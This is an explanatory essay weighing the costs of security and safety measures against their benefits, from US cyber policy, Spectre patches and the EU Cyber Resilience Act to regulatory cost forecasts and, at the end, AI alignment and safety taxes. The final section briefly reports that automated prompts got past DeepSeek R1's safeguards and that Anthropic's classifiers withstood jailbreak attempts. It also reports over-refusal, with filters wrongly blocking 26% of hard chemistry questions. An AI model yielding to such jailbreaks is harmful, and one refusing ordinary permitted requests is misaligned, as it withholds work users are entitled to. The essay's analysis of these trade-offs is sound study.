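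The police didn't get a reliable wiretap either. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge the signal that identified their chip to the police, and so keep the encryption while blocking police access. Few private buyers wanted Clipper, and the government gave up on it within a few years. In 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists reviewed encryption systems that keep a spare key for the police. They concluded that such a system is less secure, more expensive and harder to use than the same system without the spare key. Their conclusion contradicts all three of the White House's promises.

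### The market as "the first choice"

Private companies own most American power grids, banks and phone networks. In the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), President Clinton set out how to protect them from attack. He called market incentives "the first choice", allowed regulation only after "a material failure of the market", and preferred that companies take part voluntarily. He set a deadline of May 2003, five years away, for the country to be able to protect these systems from serious deliberate attacks.

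Three months before that deadline, President George W. Bush published the White House's *The National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace*. It said that federal regulation would "not become a primary means" of securing computer networks and that the market would provide "the major impetus". Bush's officials gave a reason that doesn't depend on security paying for itself. They thought that broad rules on how companies set up their systems would settle at the lowest common denominator, soon go out of date, and could leave companies with similar systems that have the same weaknesses. This is a good argument against rules that prescribe a technology, but a weak one against making companies pay for the damage their software causes.

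*Critics Say National Cybersecurity Strategy Too Weak*, an article in the computer trade magazine CRN, said the strategy relied on "the carrot of increased revenues and profits". The security expert Bruce Schneier (2003) wrote in *American Cyberspace* that the strategy made none of "the hard choices" because it was a product of consensus.

In 2012, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins proposed a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to meet security standards. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed it. The sponsors then made the standards voluntary and added incentives for meeting them, but the Chamber still objected. Senate majority leader Harry Reid complained that this was "still not good enough for the Chamber of Commerce" (Congressional Record, 2012). In August the bill got 52 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed to go forward, as the Benton Institute's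 *Cybersecurity Act fails Senate vote* reports. It failed again in November.

According to Congressional Digest, the Chamber thought the government would still be too involved in writing the standards, while technology companies mostly favoured the bill. Much of the opposition came from more traditional businesses, especially those that stood to lose money. They evidently did not believe the standards would pay for themselves, though they may have been thinking of the paperwork, or of the risk that voluntary standards would later become compulsory.

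With no law in place, President Obama issued *Executive Order 13636* (2013), which directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to write a "cost-effective" cybersecurity framework that companies could choose to follow. Obama said he wanted to encourage "efficiency, innovation, and economic prosperity while promoting safety, security" and privacy. The order gave regulators no new powers. It directed officials to design incentives for companies to join, though companies would hardly need them if following the framework paid for itself. It also barred officials from putting commercial software on the list of infrastructure at greatest risk.

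In the White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023), President Biden's officials rejected the market-first policy. They granted that voluntary measures had brought "meaningful improvements" but wrote that "market forces alone have not been enough". They argued that the market often put companies that invested in security at a disadvantage, and that rules could keep firms from being "trapped in a competition to underspend their peers". The same reasoning had justified safety rules for every carmaker in 1966. Biden's officials wanted mandatory standards in critical sectors and a law making software companies liable for careless security, though Congress did not pass one. They dropped the claim that security pays for companies but still claimed that it doesn't conflict with innovation, promising to do all this "while preserving innovation".

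### Who pays for a break-in

In a 2001 paper, *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson had explained why the market would fall short. He argued that systems often fail because the people who could protect them don't suffer from the failure.

One of his examples was cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund the money or prove the customer wrong. In Britain the customer usually had to prove the bank wrong. British banks therefore had less reason to be careful, and they suffered more fraud even though they spent more on security.

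People want the software that everyone else already uses, so the first company to win a large market can often keep it. Anderson thought it was rational for a company in this position to ship a flawed product early and fix it in later versions. The flaws mostly hurt its customers, who have usually signed away their right to sue. Buyers also can't tell secure software from insecure software, so they won't pay extra for a seller's promise of security. Patients can't judge drugs for themselves either, but the FDA checks drugs for them.

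Users' insecure computers can also harm other people. Anderson cited the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might pay $100 for software that protects their own computer but wouldn't pay $1 to stop hackers from using that computer to attack Amazon.

Companies that are hacked lose money, but often not much. In 2016 Sasha Romanosky of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied a database of about 12,000 cyber incidents and found that a typical one cost the company less than $200,000, about 0.4% of its annual revenue. He suggested that companies may already be spending about as much on security as makes financial sense for them. His figures don't include what the incidents cost customers.

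### How much security a company should buy

Even a company that bears every loss itself will not buy full protection. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, published a model that is still the standard way to show this. Let *L* be the company's loss from a breach, *v* the chance of a breach if it spends nothing more on security, and *S*(*z*) the chance if it spends *z*. The company's expected gain from spending *z* is

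[*v* − *S*(*z*)] × *L* − *z*

The company should keep spending until another dollar on security saves only one dollar in expected losses. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for the two broad families of *S* they examined, this amount is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss *vL*. Jan Willemson later found other forms of *S* with a higher limit, and no company knows its own *S* precisely, so companies can't rely on the 37% figure to set a budget. The reason for stopping early depends less on the exact form of *S*, because each additional dollar usually buys less protection than the last.

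Suppose a breach would cost a company $1 million and has a 40% chance of happening without new security spending. Spending another *z* dollars on security lowers that chance to *S*(*z*) = 0.4 / (1 + *z*/25,000), so $25,000 halves it and $50,000 cuts it to a third of its original level. The breach would also cost other people, such as customers whose bank details leak, a total of $3 million.

| Spending on security | Chance of a breach | Company's total cost | Everyone's total cost |
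|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | $400,000 | $1,600,000 |
| $25,000 | 20% | $225,000 | $825,000 |
| $75,000 | 10% | $175,000 | $475,000 |
| $175,000 | 5% | $225,000 | $375,000 |
| $375,000 | 2.5% | $400,000 | $475,000 |

The total costs include the spending itself. The company does best by spending $75,000, and a consultant who tells it that security pays is correct up to that amount. The best amount for everyone together is $175,000. The extra $100,000 prevents $200,000 of expected harm, but only $50,000 of that harm would fall on the company, so it won't spend the money unless someone requires it to.

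A mandate can also overshoot, since at $375,000 everyone together is worse off than at $175,000.

### A minute a day

Much of the burden of security is users' time, which doesn't appear in any company's accounts. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, estimated the value of that time in a 2009 paper, *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities*. He counted 180 million American adults online and valued their time at twice the minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour, so an hour from each of them was worth $2.6 billion.

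Experts advised people to check web addresses carefully to avoid phishing, in which criminals imitate a bank's website to steal passwords. If everybody spent one minute a day on this, their time would cost $15.9 billion a year. That is more than 200 times the direct losses from phishing, which Herley put at about $60 million a year. His estimate was low, but even the $3.2 billion estimated for 2007 in a survey by the consultancy Gartner is only a fifth of the cost of the time.

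Herley also gave a simple way to check security advice. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and takes each victim ten hours to put right. That averages six minutes per user per year, so a precaution against the attack isn't worthwhile if it takes each user more than about one second a day. He concluded that users are often sensible to ignore security advice.

His argument is weaker in the workplace, where one employee's careless click can expose a whole company. But the people who write security rules seldom bear the burden of the time the rules take, so they have little reason to drop the useless ones. Many employers used to make staff change their passwords every few months. In 2010 researchers at the University of North Carolina studied old passwords from more than 7,000 accounts and found that someone who knew a user's previous password could often work out the next one, in 41%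 of cases within seconds on an ordinary computer. In 2017 NIST advised organisations to stop requiring routine changes. Dropping the rule saved users time and barely reduced security, so it was a real win-win, but it came only after people had spent years making up new passwords.

### Patches that slowed computers down

In January 2018 researchers, including some at Google, revealed two serious flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, in the design of processors. A modern processor saves time by predicting what a program will do next and starting on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor throws away the result, but traces remain in its fast memory. A hostile program can use those traces to work out passwords and other secrets. The flaws affected most computers then in use.

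The fixes had to restrict some of the techniques that made processors fast. For Meltdown, engineers separated the operating system's memory from that of other programs, so a computer takes longer each time it switches between a program and the operating system. Programs that make this switch constantly, such as databases, slow down most.

Intel, which made most of the affected chips, said that the average user should not see a significant slowdown, which was roughly true. Microsoft expected slowdowns of less than 10% on recent PCs running Windows 10, which most people would not notice, but it expected most people using older versions of Windows on older PCs to notice a slowdown. On servers, Intel's own tests found a loss of 0–2% for ordinary calculations, 4% for a simulated stockbroker's transactions and up to 25% in one storage test. The slowdowns therefore mostly affected people with old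 computers and companies running busy servers, none of whom had chosen the chips' design.

Better engineering later recovered some of the lost speed. Google published a technique that protected against one of the Spectre flaws with almost no slowdown, and announced that it had protected its cloud customers "without impacting performance", which was probably true for most of them. But such improvements took time and expertise to find. In 2019 Xiang Ren and colleagues at the University of Toronto studied Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, and traced most of its slowdowns over seven years to 11 changes, including the Meltdown and Spectre fixes. Switching off all 11 made two popular web server programs up to a third faster. Not all of the changes were for security, and the researchers showed that engineers could remove most of the slowdown caused by two of the security changes.

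Although the fixes had costs, they were worth installing on shared servers, where one customer's program might read another's secrets, and hardly anyone argued otherwise.

### Rust in Android

Google's experience with its phone software, Android, is the best-measured case of security that also speeds up work. Most of Android was written in C and C++, languages that let a program read or write memory it shouldn't touch. Attackers exploit these memory errors, which for years accounted for most of Android's serious security flaws. Rust, a newer language, has stricter rules. A tool checks them before the program runs, so the finished program is about as fast as one written in C++.

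Google began letting programmers use Rust in Android in 2021. It steered them towards Rust and other memory-safe languages for new code and left most of the old code alone. Android's memory flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. In November 2025 Google reported that they made up less than 20% of Android's security flaws, down from 76%. It had found one potential memory flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, which it fixed before release, compared with roughly 1,000 per million lines in its old C and C++ code.

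Google also reported that Rust sped up delivery. Changes written in Rust spent 25% less time in review than those in C++, and engineers had to roll them back about a quarter as often. These gains are less certain than the drop in flaws. Google was judging its own project, and programmers who volunteer for a new language may be better than average, though no plausible difference in skill would explain a thousandfold gap in memory flaws.

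The switch did take time at first. Google spent 18 months preparing Android for Rust before it announced the change. In a survey of more than 1,000 of its programmers who had used Rust, about a third said they became as productive in it as in their other languages within two months, and just over half said they did within four months. Google could wait for the benefits, but a small company with a product due soon may not be able to.

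Clinton and Bush would have seen this as the market working. Google paid for the switch and benefited from fewer bugs to fix and faster delivery, so no government had to require it. Spectre and Meltdown were different because the chipmakers had already sold the chips, and most of the slowdown fell on the buyers.

### Europe's mandate

The EU has made sellers responsible for security. Its Cyber Resilience Act, proposed in 2022 and in force since December 2024, covers almost every product with software that can connect to other devices, from baby monitors to operating systems. Manufacturers must design products securely, sell none with known exploitable flaws, and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. The most serious breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

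The European Commission forecast in 2022 that the Act would cost manufacturers up to €29 billion, about 2% of the industry's annual sales of €1,485 billion. It expected the Act to save companies that suffer cyber incidents between €180 billion and €290 billion a year. Even if the full cost recurred every year, the savings would be at least six times as large. The estimated savings depend on a guess about how many attacks the rules will prevent, but the estimate would have to be very wrong for the Act to cost more than it saves.

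Most of the savings would go to the manufacturers' customers, which is why voluntary action wasn't enough.

The first draft had overlooked the volunteers who maintain much open-source software and have no customers to pass costs on to. Many commercial products contain their code, which anyone may use for free. The draft exempted open-source work done outside a commercial activity, but defined commercial activity broadly. In April 2023 the Python Software Foundation, the charity behind one of the world's most popular programming languages, warned that the rules could make it liable for products it earned nothing from. If volunteers had stopped offering their code in Europe, the Act would have made products worse and perhaps less secure.

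Lawmakers responded in the final Act, under which people who only contribute code to somebody else's project have no duties. Foundations that support open-source projects became "stewards", with lighter duties and no fines, and companies must check the free components they put in their products. Volunteers may still have extra work, because companies that have to check a component will probably write to its maintainer with questions.

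The first duties under the Act have applied since 11 September 2026, and the Act will apply in full from December 2027 (Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*). A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a guide from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

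In 2023 more than 50 security experts objected that rapid reporting would give governments a collection of unfixed flaws, which hackers could steal or spy agencies could use. Supporters replied that the duty covers only flaws attackers are already exploiting, and that warnings help other defenders. Still, a flaw known to one gang becomes more dangerous if hundreds of gangs learn of it. Lawmakers took this risk seriously, and the Act lets authorities delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances.

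The US has moved the other way. President Trump's cyber strategy of March 2026 warns against reducing cyber defence to a "costly checklist", according to law.co.il's *Trump Administration Releases New National Cybersecurity Strategy and AI Policy* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the strategy's section on regulation one of the clearest departures from Biden's strategy. In November a White House task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of leniency to companies that voluntarily report flaws and attacks, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Leniency may well bring in more reports, because companies that fear punishment tend to keep quiet, but it does nothing to protect the customers of a company that finds security unprofitable.

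### Patching in a hurry

Fixing flaws can also cause breakdowns. In November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. AI tools now find flaws so quickly that companies are hurrying to patch them before hackers strike, and rushed patches can cause failures. The government said it had no sign that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them.

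Security work did not cause all of the trouble. Newsroom America's summary attributes the 13 November grounding of flights across the US to decades-old radar and telecommunications equipment, so that disruption was closer to a cost of not spending. But experts quoted in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) thought patching was now a major cause of some outages. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged that patching could cause "short-term disruption".

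Whether a company should test a patch before installing it depends on how soon attackers are likely to exploit the flaw it fixes. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs $500,000, and three days of testing would cut the chance to 0.5%. Testing then saves $7,500 on average. If each day without the patch carries a 0.1% risk of a $4 million break-in, waiting three days costs $12,000 on average, and the company should install the patch at once. If the daily risk is half that, waiting costs $6,000 and the company should test first.

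In 2002 Steve Beattie and colleagues used data on real patches to work out when administrators should install them. They found that the best times were about 10 and 30 days after release, when other people had usually discovered which patches were faulty. That advice assumed that attackers were slow. If AI helps attackers exploit a new flaw within hours, companies will be right to patch sooner, and their customers will have to put up with more outages from faulty patches.

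## How official cost estimates are made and how accurate they prove

Before a government imposes a national rule, officials usually write an impact analysis of its costs and benefits. If a minister says that a rule costs nothing, the impact analysis is the first place to check.

### A rule about heaters

Suppose a government is considering a rule that every portable heater must switch off when it tips over. Officials start with the baseline, their forecast of what would happen without the rule. People buy 5 million heaters a year, and manufacturers would fit the switch to 2 million anyway, so the rule adds 3 million switches a year. At $8 each, those switches would bring the cost of complying to $24 million a year.

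Officials expect those switches to prevent four deaths. To compare deaths with dollars, they use the value of a statistical life, which is estimated from how much money people accept or pay for small changes in their risk of dying. Suppose 100,000 workers each want an extra $100 to take on a one-in-100,000 chance of dying. One of them would be expected to die, and together they would receive $10 million. At that value, preventing four deaths counts as a $40 million benefit.

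Agencies then discount later costs and benefits, counting them as worth less because money in hand can earn a return. Suppose the fires would happen when the heaters are about ten years old. At a rate of 3% a year, the $40 million is worth $29.8 million today and the rule passes, but at 7% it is worth $20.3 million and the rule fails. American guidance from 2003 called for trying both rates. President Biden's officials switched to 2% in 2023, and President Trump restored the old guidance in 2025.

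The figure of four deaths is a guess. If the true number is between two and six, the benefits at a 3% discount rate are between $14.9 million and $44.6 million. Officials should publish that range, though politicians seldom quote it.

The baseline, meaning what would have happened without a rule, causes the most trouble because nobody can observe it. The Office of Management and Budget's *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), a report to Congress, gives an example. In 2000 OSHA issued a rule against strains and similar injuries at work, and forecast that it would cut them from about 647,000 a year to 517,000 within ten years. Congress overturned the rule in 2001, yet by 2003 the number had fallen to 435,000. A change in how employers recorded injuries probably explains some of the drop, but had the rule stayed in force, OSHA would have credited it with most of the drop.

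### When officials must weigh cost, and when they may not

Every president since Reagan has kept some version of his 1981 order that agencies compare costs with benefits. Agencies do the full analysis mainly for rules with an effect of at least $100 million a year. In the EU, the European Commission's guidelines call for an impact assessment when a proposal is likely to have significant effects. The European Parliament and national governments then amend the proposal, usually without a new estimate. The Commission's €29 billion estimate for the Cyber Resilience Act, for example, dates from before lawmakers rewrote the duties of open-source volunteers.

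Some laws forbid officials to act on the comparison. The US Clean Air Act tells the EPA to set air quality standards that are "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. In 1997 the EPA tightened its standards for ozone and fine particles, and trucking and manufacturing groups argued that it should have considered the cost. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Whitman v American Trucking Associations* (2001). The justices reasoned that cost could so easily cancel out the health evidence that Congress would have said so expressly if it had wanted the EPA to consider it. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Act "unambiguously bars cost considerations", as Grist reported.

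Justice Stephen Breyer separately reasoned that Congress had wanted to force industry to invent cleaner technology, which makes early cost estimates less important and harder to get right. In 1970, carmakers said that cutting exhaust pollution by 90% would cost too much, but engineers then developed the catalytic converter.

The EPA estimated the cost of the 1997 standards because the president's order required it. It forecast costs of $10 billion to $22 billion a year and benefits of $20 billion to $120 billion. The figures were public, but the EPA could not legally use them to set the standards.

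### Forecasts against outcomes

Few people check official cost forecasts against what happened. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared officials' forecasts for 28 rules, most of them American, with later studies of the results. It counted a forecast as accurate if the result came within 25% of it. Officials had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only three.

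The White House budget office did a similar exercise for 47 federal rules in its 2005 report and got a more even result. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, reviewed 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and found too little evidence to say whether the agency generally overestimates or underestimates costs.

| Review | Rules | Cost forecast too high | Too low | Accurate, unclear or unchecked |
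|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues (total cost) | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| Office of Management and Budget | 47 | 16 | 12 | 19 |
| Fraas and colleagues (cost per unit, such as a plant or a ton) | 13 | 4 | 2 | 7 |

One reason a cost forecast can prove too high is that somebody finds a cheaper method. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), an earlier version of the study, describes a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle. Farmers were expected to have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but they changed their practices after the limit took effect and had to destroy three cows.

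Industry's forecasts can be much worse than the government's. In 1974 the plastics industry warned that a strict workplace limit on vinyl chloride, a gas that causes liver cancer, could eliminate around two million jobs. Within a year, firms had a new process that stripped the gas out of the plastic, and they spent 20–25% of what OSHA had predicted. Before the acid rain programme, industry estimates of the cost of removing a ton of sulphur dioxide were as high as $1,500. In the late 1990s, permits to emit a ton sold for $75 to $150.

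The permit price understates the programme's cost because it leaves out what power companies had already spent on equipment. The EPA's forecast for the total cost of the first phase was about right.

An honest forecast of ruin can also turn out to be wrong. Harrington and colleagues point out that when an industry's protests delay a rule, its engineers have more time to look for cheaper methods. If the rule had taken effect at once, the cost might have been close to the original forecast. Firms spent the two years before the American rule on ozone-depleting chemicals searching hard for substitutes.

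Officials have their own reasons to estimate high. Much of their data comes from the firms they regulate, a problem that Public Citizen's *Not Too Costly, After All* (2004) emphasises. Some EPA staff deliberately estimate the most a rule could cost, so that the rule will survive in court. Companies also complain loudly when an estimate is too low, but nobody has much reason to complain when it is too high.

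Other cost forecasts were too high because the rule did less than officials had planned. In the heater example, if manufacturers would have fitted the switch to 4 million heaters anyway, the rule costs $8 million instead of $24 million, but it prevents one or two deaths instead of four. The lower cost makes the rule look like a bargain only if the smaller benefit is ignored.

Steelmakers spent far less than OSHA expected on its 1976 rule for coke ovens, which give off cancer-causing fumes, mainly because many of them didn't comply. Harrington and colleagues therefore count the total cost as overestimated. The Office of Management and Budget lists it as underestimated, because the equipment the rule called for proved unfeasible and full compliance would have cost more than OSHA thought. Both labels are defensible, so the totals in the table are less certain than they look.

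The errors about benefits were more one-sided. According to the 2005 report, officials had overestimated the benefits of 19 rules, including the airbag rule, underestimated them for two and estimated them accurately for 18. Later researchers found no benefit from three workplace rules, on logging, scaffolding and electric power. The Office of Management and Budget warned that its 47 rules were only the ones somebody had studied, fewer than a tenth of the major rules of the period. The Center for Progressive Regulation (CPR), a group of scholars who favour strong rules, had already complained that the draft report was misleading, since there was considerable evidence that agencies routinely overestimate costs.

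Morgenstern, who had worked on the original study, later summarised 34 comparisons across 24 rules in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (2018). He found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits, but the largest error was an underestimate of costs. The EPA had expected firms to produce large volumes of fuel from grasses and farm waste, and the technology didn't arrive. In 2013 the price of the credits that fuel companies need to comply with the renewable fuel rule exceeded the EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400%.

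### What the comparisons leave out

People who say that safety and innovation don't conflict can fairly cite the cattle and vinyl chloride cases, and the record is a good reason to doubt an industry that predicts collapse. But nearly all of these studies compare forecast with actual spending on compliance. A study might find that a filter cost half what officials expected, but it wouldn't show whether a firm gave up a new product to pay for it.

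According to Harrington and colleagues, official analyses always count equipment and running costs but rarely count enforcement. They normally leave out disrupted production, managers' attention, discouraged investment and slowed innovation. They also leave out any clean technology that a rule stimulates, so the omissions don't all make regulation look less costly.

Estimates of the missing costs vary widely. In one study of steel plants, each dollar of reported spending on pollution control was associated with up to $12 of total cost. Another study, covering 11 industries, put the figure at 80 cents, which would mean that savings elsewhere in the factory more than offset the missing costs.

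Lost competition is especially hard to see. *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan 2012) estimates that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act made it much more expensive to enter the American cement industry and caused a loss of between $810 million and $3.2 billion. An ordinary analysis would miss the harm to customers. It would also show existing cement makers losing from the rule, when they gained from having fewer rivals.

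Fraas and colleagues were unconvinced by Ryan's study and left it out of their review. The permits he blamed cost less than $10,000 a plant, which seems too little to keep competitors away. His method also attributes every change after 1990 to the amendments, although foreign competition changed over the same years and officials were enforcing older rules more strictly. These objections are reasonable, but they leave the cost of lost competition unknown, and impact analyses usually count unknown costs as zero.

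In the case of the drug laws, a study comparing the forecast and actual cost of running trials after 1962 would have left out the fall in the number of new drugs, which was critics' main worry. It would also have left out patients' losses from delay.

### Does cost-benefit analysis undervalue safety?

In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Ackerman and the law professor Heinzerling argued that cost-benefit analysis is biased against protection. Costs are already in dollars, while many benefits are given a dubious dollar value or none. They considered wages a poor guide to the value of life, since a worker in a dangerous job may not know the risk or may have no other offer. They also objected that discounting reduces the weight given to harms that take decades to appear. At 7%, a cancer death 50 years from now counts for about 3% of a death today.

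Frank Ackerman, Lisa Heinzerling and Rachel Massey reconstructed the cost-benefit analysis that officials might have done before three celebrated decisions: removing lead from petrol, keeping dams out of the Grand Canyon, and limiting workers' exposure to vinyl chloride. They concluded that all three would have failed a cost-benefit test.

The lead case can be checked, because the EPA analysed a later, stricter limit in 1985. It forecast costs of about $600 million a year and benefits several times as large, and the analysis helped get the limit adopted under President Reagan, who favoured deregulation. By then, researchers had good data linking lead in petrol to lead in children's blood, which officials had lacked in the early 1970s. So the objection is strongest for new dangers, when the costs of acting are already clear but the evidence of harm is still limited.

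In the 2005 report, benefits fell short of forecasts far more often than they exceeded them. This is some evidence against Ackerman and Heinzerling, because if agencies habitually undervalued safety, benefits should usually have exceeded the forecasts. But the reviewers could check only benefits that somebody had counted, such as deaths prevented and tons of pollution avoided. They didn't test whether $10 million is the right value for a life, or what the uncounted benefits were worth.

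Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House's review of regulations from 2009 to 2012, is the best-known defender of the method. He argues that officials and the public react to the most vivid danger, and that a list of costs and benefits makes them look at the rest. Officials who refuse to put a price on life still have to make the choice. The heater rule costs $6 million for each death it prevents, even if no one calculates that figure, and an official who rejects the rule has decided that $6 million is too much.

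Scientists have not found a level of fine particles that is safe for everybody, so any air quality standard above zero accepts some deaths. The EPA is not allowed to defend its standard by saying that a stricter one would cost too much, so it has to argue that the evidence of harm at lower levels is too uncertain. That may be true, but this argument hides the kind of trade-off that judges told NHTSA to admit in its 1992 fuel economy case.

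This is a good argument for publishing the analysis but a weaker one for basing the decision on the total, because someone still has to judge a heater rule that passes at a 3% discount rate and fails at 7%.

### Risks on the other side

John Graham, who co-wrote the 1989 study of fuel economy and crash deaths, and the law professor Jonathan Wiener wanted analysts to consider more than money. In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), they used "target risk" for the danger a measure is meant to reduce and "countervailing risk" for any danger it creates or increases. They classified these tradeoffs by who is hurt and how.

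| | The same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| **The same kind of harm** | Risk offset: a driver with better brakes goes faster and crashes as often as before | Risk transfer: an airbag that saves adults kills a child |
| **A different kind of harm** | Risk substitution: a patient who takes aspirin to prevent a heart attack has a stomach bleed | Risk transformation: officials ban a pesticide that lingers in the environment, and farmworkers handle a more poisonous one |

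The cases on the right are the easiest to overlook, because the people who gain from the measure have no reason to notice the people it hurts. Graham later ran the White House review office from 2001 to 2006, and the 2005 report on forecasts came out during his tenure.

In 2002 the law professors Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz objected that analysts had come to look much harder for the side risks of rules than for their side benefits, which makes rules look worse than they are. Analysts do count some side benefits. The EPA, for example, credited its 1992 programme of car inspections with large fuel savings, on the theory that repaired engines would run better. But later research found that the repairs cut pollution much less than the EPA had forecast, so analysts should check side benefits as sceptically as side risks.

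## What AI safety measures cost

AI developers adopted most of their safety measures voluntarily, so nobody had to estimate the costs first, as governments do in impact analyses for the rules they impose. Evidence of the costs comes from researchers' experiments, figures that companies choose to release, and economists' models. Only the experiments and some of the company figures are measurements.

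Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost, or loss of performance, of an AI system made safe compared with one that is not. Alignment means making a system do what its developers and users intend. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano worried that people might settle for an AI less committed to doing what they want if it was more competent. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum used by many safety researchers, includes developers' time, extra computing power and weaker performance in the tax, as well as money.

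Anyone who claims that AI safety and innovation don't conflict is saying that the alignment tax is zero. According to a summary on the EA Forum, Christiano saw two ways to deal with a tax above zero. Developers can pay it, which may take persuasion or an agreement among them, or researchers can reduce it.

### Training models to behave

A developer first trains a model on a large amount of text and then fine-tunes it, using example answers or people's ratings of its answers. Early fine-tuning seemed to improve models' performance overall. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The fine-tuned models got worse at some reading and translation tests, though OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary text into the training. The same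 year, Anthropic found that fine-tuning models to be helpful and harmless weakened its small models but improved its larger ones on many tests.

These gains came mostly from training models to follow instructions, which customers want anyway. Anthropic's researchers found that this training often conflicts with training models to refuse dangerous requests.

The tax became easier to see in 2025, in models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one such model, R1, and said the final stage of training made it more harmless while "simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". Other researchers soon reported that automatically generated prompts got past R1's safeguards every time.

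In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could have both safety and reasoning ability. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a publicly downloadable reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In one set of examples the model refused after a short, fixed thought, while in the other, called SafeChain, it reasoned at length first. They then gave it two mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and counted how often it answered 1,000 new harmful questions.

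| Version of the model | Average score on the three tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training the model on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but left it worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. Training it on SafeChain instead lowered its reasoning score by 7 points, and it still answered nearly a third of the harmful questions.

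The loss is real, but much of it may come from a crude method. Huang and colleagues trained the model on the same brief thought repeatedly, which is likely to teach it to stop reasoning. They call their process a simplified version of what companies do, and a company can mix reasoning exercises into the safety training. Their measure of harm is also crude. One of the questions asked for a Spanish swear word, so the drop from 60.4% to 0.8% on this measure overstates how much safer the model became.

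Results for other models varied. DeepSeek32B lost only 1 point on GPQA after SafeChain training, probably because the examples came from a related DeepSeek model and resembled its own reasoning. But its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points on GPQA and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before. The SafeChain paper had reported that the training improved reasoning on some tests. Huang and colleagues found a loss on all three of theirs, and nobody has fully explained the difference.

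Training the model on the short refusals took only ten minutes on eight chips, but its users would have got worse answers.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work with similar results. It defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety training "will inevitably" cause. That builds the conclusion into the definition, just as the claim that well-designed rules never hurt innovation does. In one study the survey covers, the best remedy was to merge the model from before safety training with the one from after it, which reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

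Researchers have since tried other remedies, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several. In one study, shorter chains of reasoning in the safety examples gave a better trade-off. Another method freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning so that safety training can't change them. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) first trains the model on examples of careful reasoning about safety, then selects questions of medium difficulty and rewards the model for answers that a program can check.

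In that paper, the tax is the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, so a model that scores as well as before has a tax of zero. This is a sensible measure, but it leaves out what the developer could have gained by spending the same effort elsewhere. Suppose a model scores 60 before safety training and 61 after. If the same effort spent on mathematics would have raised the score to 64, the developer gave up 3 points by choosing safety training.

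### Filters on requests and answers

A developer can also add filters instead of changing the model itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes the best-known system. One filter reads the user's request and another reads the answer as the model writes it, and they stop the conversation if it turns to subjects such as making chemical weapons. A prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to break it but refused too many harmless requests. Compared with the model without filters, the improved version refused an additional 0.38 percentage points of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more compute.

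The average refusal rate hides differences between users. The filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of the much harder ones in GPQA. A student would hardly have noticed the filter, while a research chemist might have found the model useless for part of their work. The Anthropic team found that larger filters generally made fewer of these mistakes. They also need more compute, so the company can spare chemists some wrongful refusals by spending more on compute.

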